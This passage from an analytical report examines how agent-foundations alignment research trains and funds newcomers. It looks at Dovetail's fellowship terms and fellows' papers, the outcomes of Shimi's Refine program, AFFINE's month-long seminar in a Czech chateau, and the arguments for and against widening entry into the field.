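| Full-time pay, annual rate | £36,000 | £62,400 |
| Pay for ten full-time weeks | About £6,900 | £12,000 |
| Possible extension | Up to a year | If funding allowed |
| Living in the UK | Preferred | Required |

The pay rate was 73% higher in 2026 than in 2025, but a newcomer without savings might have preferred the 2025 offer. Someone who stayed for a year on the 2025 terms would have earned £36,000, three times as much as a 2026 fellow who left after ten weeks. In 2025, Dovetail described the first ten weeks as an extended work trial and expected the group to produce something about every quarter after that. Someone who gave up a job in June for the 2026 fellowship had to be ready to look for another in August.

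The residence rule came with the funding and narrowed who could join Dovetail, which had no office and had been fairly open. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail and Vanessa Kosoy's group, CORAL, among 15 projects exploring mathematical ways to verify, understand and control AI systems, with budgets of up to £500,000 each. If Dovetail's budget was the full £500,000, it could pay for eight person-years at the 2026 rate, before any employment costs. This doesn't directly help a theorist in Brazil, but a British theorist who takes a Dovetail place might leave one more grant for somebody elsewhere.

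At least seven people took part in the round that began in November 2025. They included a physics undergraduate and someone with a background in theoretical physics and its philosophy who was moving toward research on the inner workings of trained models. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists talks by five of them on their projects in January and February 2026.

One project became a paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), within about three months. It extends a theorem by Richens and colleagues, who showed that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone can approximately reconstruct its environment by questioning it. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can bet on heads or tails at odds you set. By varying the odds and watching when it switches, you learn what probability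 of heads its choices imply. The original theorem covered only agents that never act at random, in environments they can observe completely. The paper removes both restrictions, so an agent cannot avoid containing a model of its environment by choosing some of its actions at random. It also proves the result for agents that can achieve fewer goals.

Another fellow, Winter Cross, worked on when a policy's behavior reveals something about its internal structure. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* treats a policy as a machine that moves between a finite number of states by fixed rules. Cross proves that if such a machine behaves robustly, something concrete follows about its structure. The proof is a step toward the much harder conjecture that anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one.

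This is a clear improvement on Altair's first fellows, who after three months had written no papers and had only two small original results. Part of the reason may be that Dovetail had suitable problems ready. Its 2025 advertisement listed the problem of adapting the theorem of Richens and colleagues to a more plausible set of goals, which is close to what Cifuentes did. A mathematician can start on a problem like that in the first week. But a short fellowship risks favoring questions that somebody has already stated precisely, and in a pre-paradigmatic field these may not be the most important.

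Dovetail wanted a write-up from each fellow in the summer 2026 round, but it does not appear to have published an account of that round. It also has not reported how many fellows from either round stayed in agent foundations, which would be a better measure of whether paying people to learn brings more of them into the field.

### Refine and the search for original thinkers

An earlier program, Refine, asked participants to come up with their own research directions in theoretical alignment generally. It ran from August to October 2022 at Conjecture, an alignment company, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Adam Shimi, who ran it, wanted to produce researchers whose agendas differed radically from existing ones, as Wentworth's and Kosoy's had. In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he scores the program zero out of five on that aim.

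Two of the five participants were pursuing research ideas of their own, though not radically different ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training first. Together, the participants had written about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, and Shimi found some of them exciting.

Five people are too few to say much about the success rate. If each participant had a 20% chance of developing a radically new agenda, there would be a 33% chance that none of them did. Even if each had a 45% chance, the chance that none succeeded would be about 5%. Shimi was also writing only a few weeks after the program ended, and a participant with a strange idea may need another year to find out whether it can become an agenda.

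He blamed his choice of where to advertise. He had used effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups, so most applicants came from a similar background, and he had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. A commenter said that MATS, the mentoring program, recruited from nearly the same communities. PIBBSS, a program that brings in researchers from other disciplines, had recruited a more varied group but still had trouble with the social sciences.

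Shimi also wished he had selected more strongly for people who were eager to start on theoretical alignment at once, could generate ideas, could admit mistakes, and could tolerate "the emotional and material difficulties of independent research". Selecting for that tolerance would partly select for financial security, since a person with rich parents can put up with a year of uncertain income more easily than someone who supports a family. An interviewer might mistake that security for determination.

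All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done, but the program completely missed its main target.

### AFFINE's month in the Czech countryside

In spring 2026, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) tried to teach more people than its mentors could supervise individually. Thirty participants spent April 28 to May 28 at a chateau in Hostačov. They could use an app to list topics they could explain and book sessions with each other. The organizers thought this would help the teacher as well as the student, because explaining an idea forces a person to reorganize it. AFFINE also held talks and workshops four days a week, and participants organized their own sessions on two other days each week.

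AFFINE thanked 19 mentors after the seminar, about two for every three participants, although several stayed only briefly or gave talks by video. It had planned to have two full-time mentors on site. Peer teaching probably made the mentors' time go further than individual supervision would have, but the seminar does not show that newcomers can manage without them.

Participants did not have to produce anything. The organizers wanted them to think about the whole alignment problem, including parts where nobody could make much progress in a month. This weakens the selection against people like Alice, the newcomer in Wentworth's story who picks a hard problem and soon has no results to show. But participants did not believe at first that output was optional, and they tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. One participant described a compulsory session halfway through in which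 the organizers told everyone to focus less on legible output. AFFINE concluded that the best method was simply to tell people the goal.

Participants might still struggle to get funding after returning home, because the next funder will probably want to see some work, and a month of arguments at a whiteboard leaves little to attach to an application. The seminar may have helped more with contacts. A month later, participants were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there.

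Attendance was free, with food and lodging included and some money for travel. But people at the chateau had to take part full time and could not keep even a part-time job. AFFINE was still looking for money for stipends when it invited applications, so applicants could not count on help with rent at home. A parent of three young children asked whether they could come for full working days and go home to their family, who could move near Prague for the month. AFFINE was open to stays of two or three weeks, and to remote participation by exceptional applicants. After a surge of applications, it opened an online version to people anywhere, which Bagiński and Roberts announced in April in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*. This made attendance easier for parents, though online participants miss the conversations at meals.

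*One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* reports that the organizers had budgeted $179,520 to prepare and run the month for about 35 people. If they kept to the budget, the month cost about $6,000 for each of the thirty participants.

| | Dovetail's first paid group | Dovetail, 2026 | AFFINE seminar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per participant | $6,000 | £12,000 | $6,000 |
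| Full-time weeks | About 6 | 10 | About 4 |
| Main use of the money | Wages | Wages | Lodging, food and running the event |

The figures for Dovetail leave out its leaders' time. Even so, AFFINE's cost per week is in the same range, and AFFINE did not pay its participants.

On a scale of one to ten, participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. They rated its long-term effect on their productivity at 8 and on their mental state at 8.1.

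Participants reported all of these results themselves one month after the seminar, too early to know the long-term effect. AFFINE told readers that the numbers don't matter. It had no comparison group, and it had said it might offer about ten participants a year-long fellowship, which gave everyone a reason to stay on good terms with the organizers. People who give up a month for a seminar will also tend to like it, and Refine's participants were just as enthusiastic. A rating of 8.6 means that people felt their understanding had changed a lot, but it could have changed for the worse.

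If AFFINE again gets more suitable applicants than it has places, it could run a better test by choosing among them by lottery and checking a year later how many of the winners and losers were doing theoretical research. But with thirty people in each group, only a large effect would be detectable. If 30% of the winners and 10% of the losers ended up in the field, the difference would be about two standard errors, which is just enough to be convincing.

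AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January 2027. The organizers want to introduce the hard problems sooner, schedule fewer activities, and leave more time for working at whiteboards.

### An institutional home

Training does not create jobs, and the field has had no large employer of its own since MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024. Soon after the closure, one supporter tried to help the former team members form an organization and find a charity to hold their funds. Most of them seemed likely to find a charity individually, but they had not agreed on a leader or a research agenda. Another supporter thought they shouldn't try to agree on an agenda and should begin with an umbrella organization for independent researchers. The first supporter mostly agreed.

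AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI members. In 2025, the fund recommended $244,000 for AFFINE's two applications, less than half of what it recommended for Sam Eisenstat's research program. AFFINE's organizers considered this relatively small, and former team members still seemed likely to apply for funding separately. The fund's evaluators may have found it easier to judge a theorist they knew than an organization that barely existed. MIRI had decided against sponsoring the whole team, but it was due to receive half of Eisenstat's money on his program's behalf.

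The simplest service an umbrella body could offer researchers on personal grants is to receive money for them from donors who give only to charities. Researchers can already get this elsewhere, as the charity Ashgro does it for AFFINE and CORAL. An umbrella body with regular income could also provide payroll, insurance and possibly visas. It could advertise jobs to newcomers too, whereas a theorist with five months of personal funding can hardly hire an assistant.

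Pooling grants could also protect people from gaps in funding. Suppose five researchers each apply for a year's salary, and each has a 75% chance of getting it. Without sharing, there is a 76% chance that at least one of them gets nothing. If they split the money equally, everyone gets 75% of a salary on average, and there is about a 10% chance that they each get less than 60%. Someone with a child or a mortgage could probably plan around the shared income more easily.

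Sharing works only if funders decide on the five applications separately. If the umbrella body submits a single application, one refusal affects everybody. Researchers with strong reputations may prefer not to join, since they would give up some of their own funding to support colleagues whom funders like less. Eisenstat, for instance, would have had little financial reason to pool his grant.

By mid-2026 AFFINE was mainly running seminars. It provides an institutional base of some kind for Abram Demski, but a permanent hub and new research organizations were still long-term plans. AFFINE was asking donors to pay its three core staff the minimum wage for two months while they planned the next seminar and a longer fellowship. Its account on the funding site Manifund shows a $10,000 donation for event preparation. The SFF expected to announce its 2026 recommendations in September, so AFFINE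 may have more money now. Resolution could also employ some theorists, though probably few newcomers.

### Objections to widening entry

Mentors are scarce, and teaching takes time away from research. Altair could not keep up with the technical work of his first four fellows, even on projects he had given them. He had let all four choose different projects, and later thought that some would have been equally happy to share one. But Harwood, who leads Dovetail with Altair, has continued to publish research, including a paper that ARIA funded.

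Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many newcomers stay. Let m be the mentor's time spent on each newcomer, in years, and p the chance that the newcomer stays in the field. Let y be the number of years they stay, and r the value of a year of their work compared with a year of the mentor's. Then teaching pays for itself if

p × y × r > m

Suppose a mentor spends a tenth of a year on each newcomer, and those who stay work for four years at half the mentor's productivity. Teaching is then worthwhile if more than one newcomer in twenty stays. If the mentor spends a quarter of a year on each, the threshold rises to one in eight. If advanced AI will arrive so soon that only one year of the newcomers' work can matter, these thresholds rise to one in five and one in two. Peer teaching reduces the mentor time each newcomer needs, which is a good argument for AFFINE's approach, but nobody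 has published a figure for the share of newcomers who stay.

Another objection is that the average quality of the work would fall. It probably would, because a field that admits more people usually admits some weaker ones. That need not make the field less likely to succeed. Suppose 20 researchers each have a 5% chance of an important result, and another 20 join who each have a 2% chance. The average chance falls from 5% to 3.5%, but the chance that at least one researcher finds an important result rises from 64% to 76%.

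The calculation assumes that people would recognize the result and that newcomers would not hinder anyone else. In agent foundations, neither assumption is safe. If twice as many posts appear and most are weak, experienced researchers will read a smaller share of them and be more likely to miss a good post by a stranger. Funders who already struggle to judge applications would have more of them to judge. Bringing in more people would therefore work better if evaluation also improved, for example through Dovetail's practice of paying applicants to write a research proposal.

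More training may also just shift the competition from training places to funded research places. Suppose 30 trained people are competing for ten funded places. Training another 30 without adding places halves everyone's chance of getting one. The field gains only if the people who award the places can identify the best of the larger group. Otherwise, 30 more people spend their time and savings on preparation, and those who can afford to keep trying longest still outlast the rest.

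That makes it harder to justify spending money on newcomers while experienced people lack funding. The budget for AFFINE's seminar would have covered nearly two person-years of research at $100,000 each, perhaps enough for the third researcher Kosoy wanted to hire at CORAL. A donor who thinks jobs are the main shortage should probably fund that post first. But a field that supports only its current members will shrink whenever one of them leaves, and Kosoy would still have needed to find someone to hire.

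Shimi gave a different reason for ending Refine after one round. He came to suspect that training people to find new research directions put off the real difficulty, working out what would solve alignment, by leaving it to the next generation. He thought this might be sensible if there were plenty of time, or for someone without ideas of their own. But he had a research plan he considered neglected, and he believed most other people who ran training programs were better at it than he was. His argument applies well to a theorist in the same position, but much less to an organizer who would not otherwise be doing research.

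The newcomers might also be more useful elsewhere. Altair thinks one more person would do more good by helping to slow AI development than by joining him. But attending a seminar doesn't necessarily keep people from other work. Several of AFFINE's participants already worked in governance or public communication, or wanted to, and had no plans to become researchers. The organizers at first considered this a flaw in their selection, but these participants reported that the month had been much more useful to them than events about governance, and the organizers now want to invite some people like them every time.
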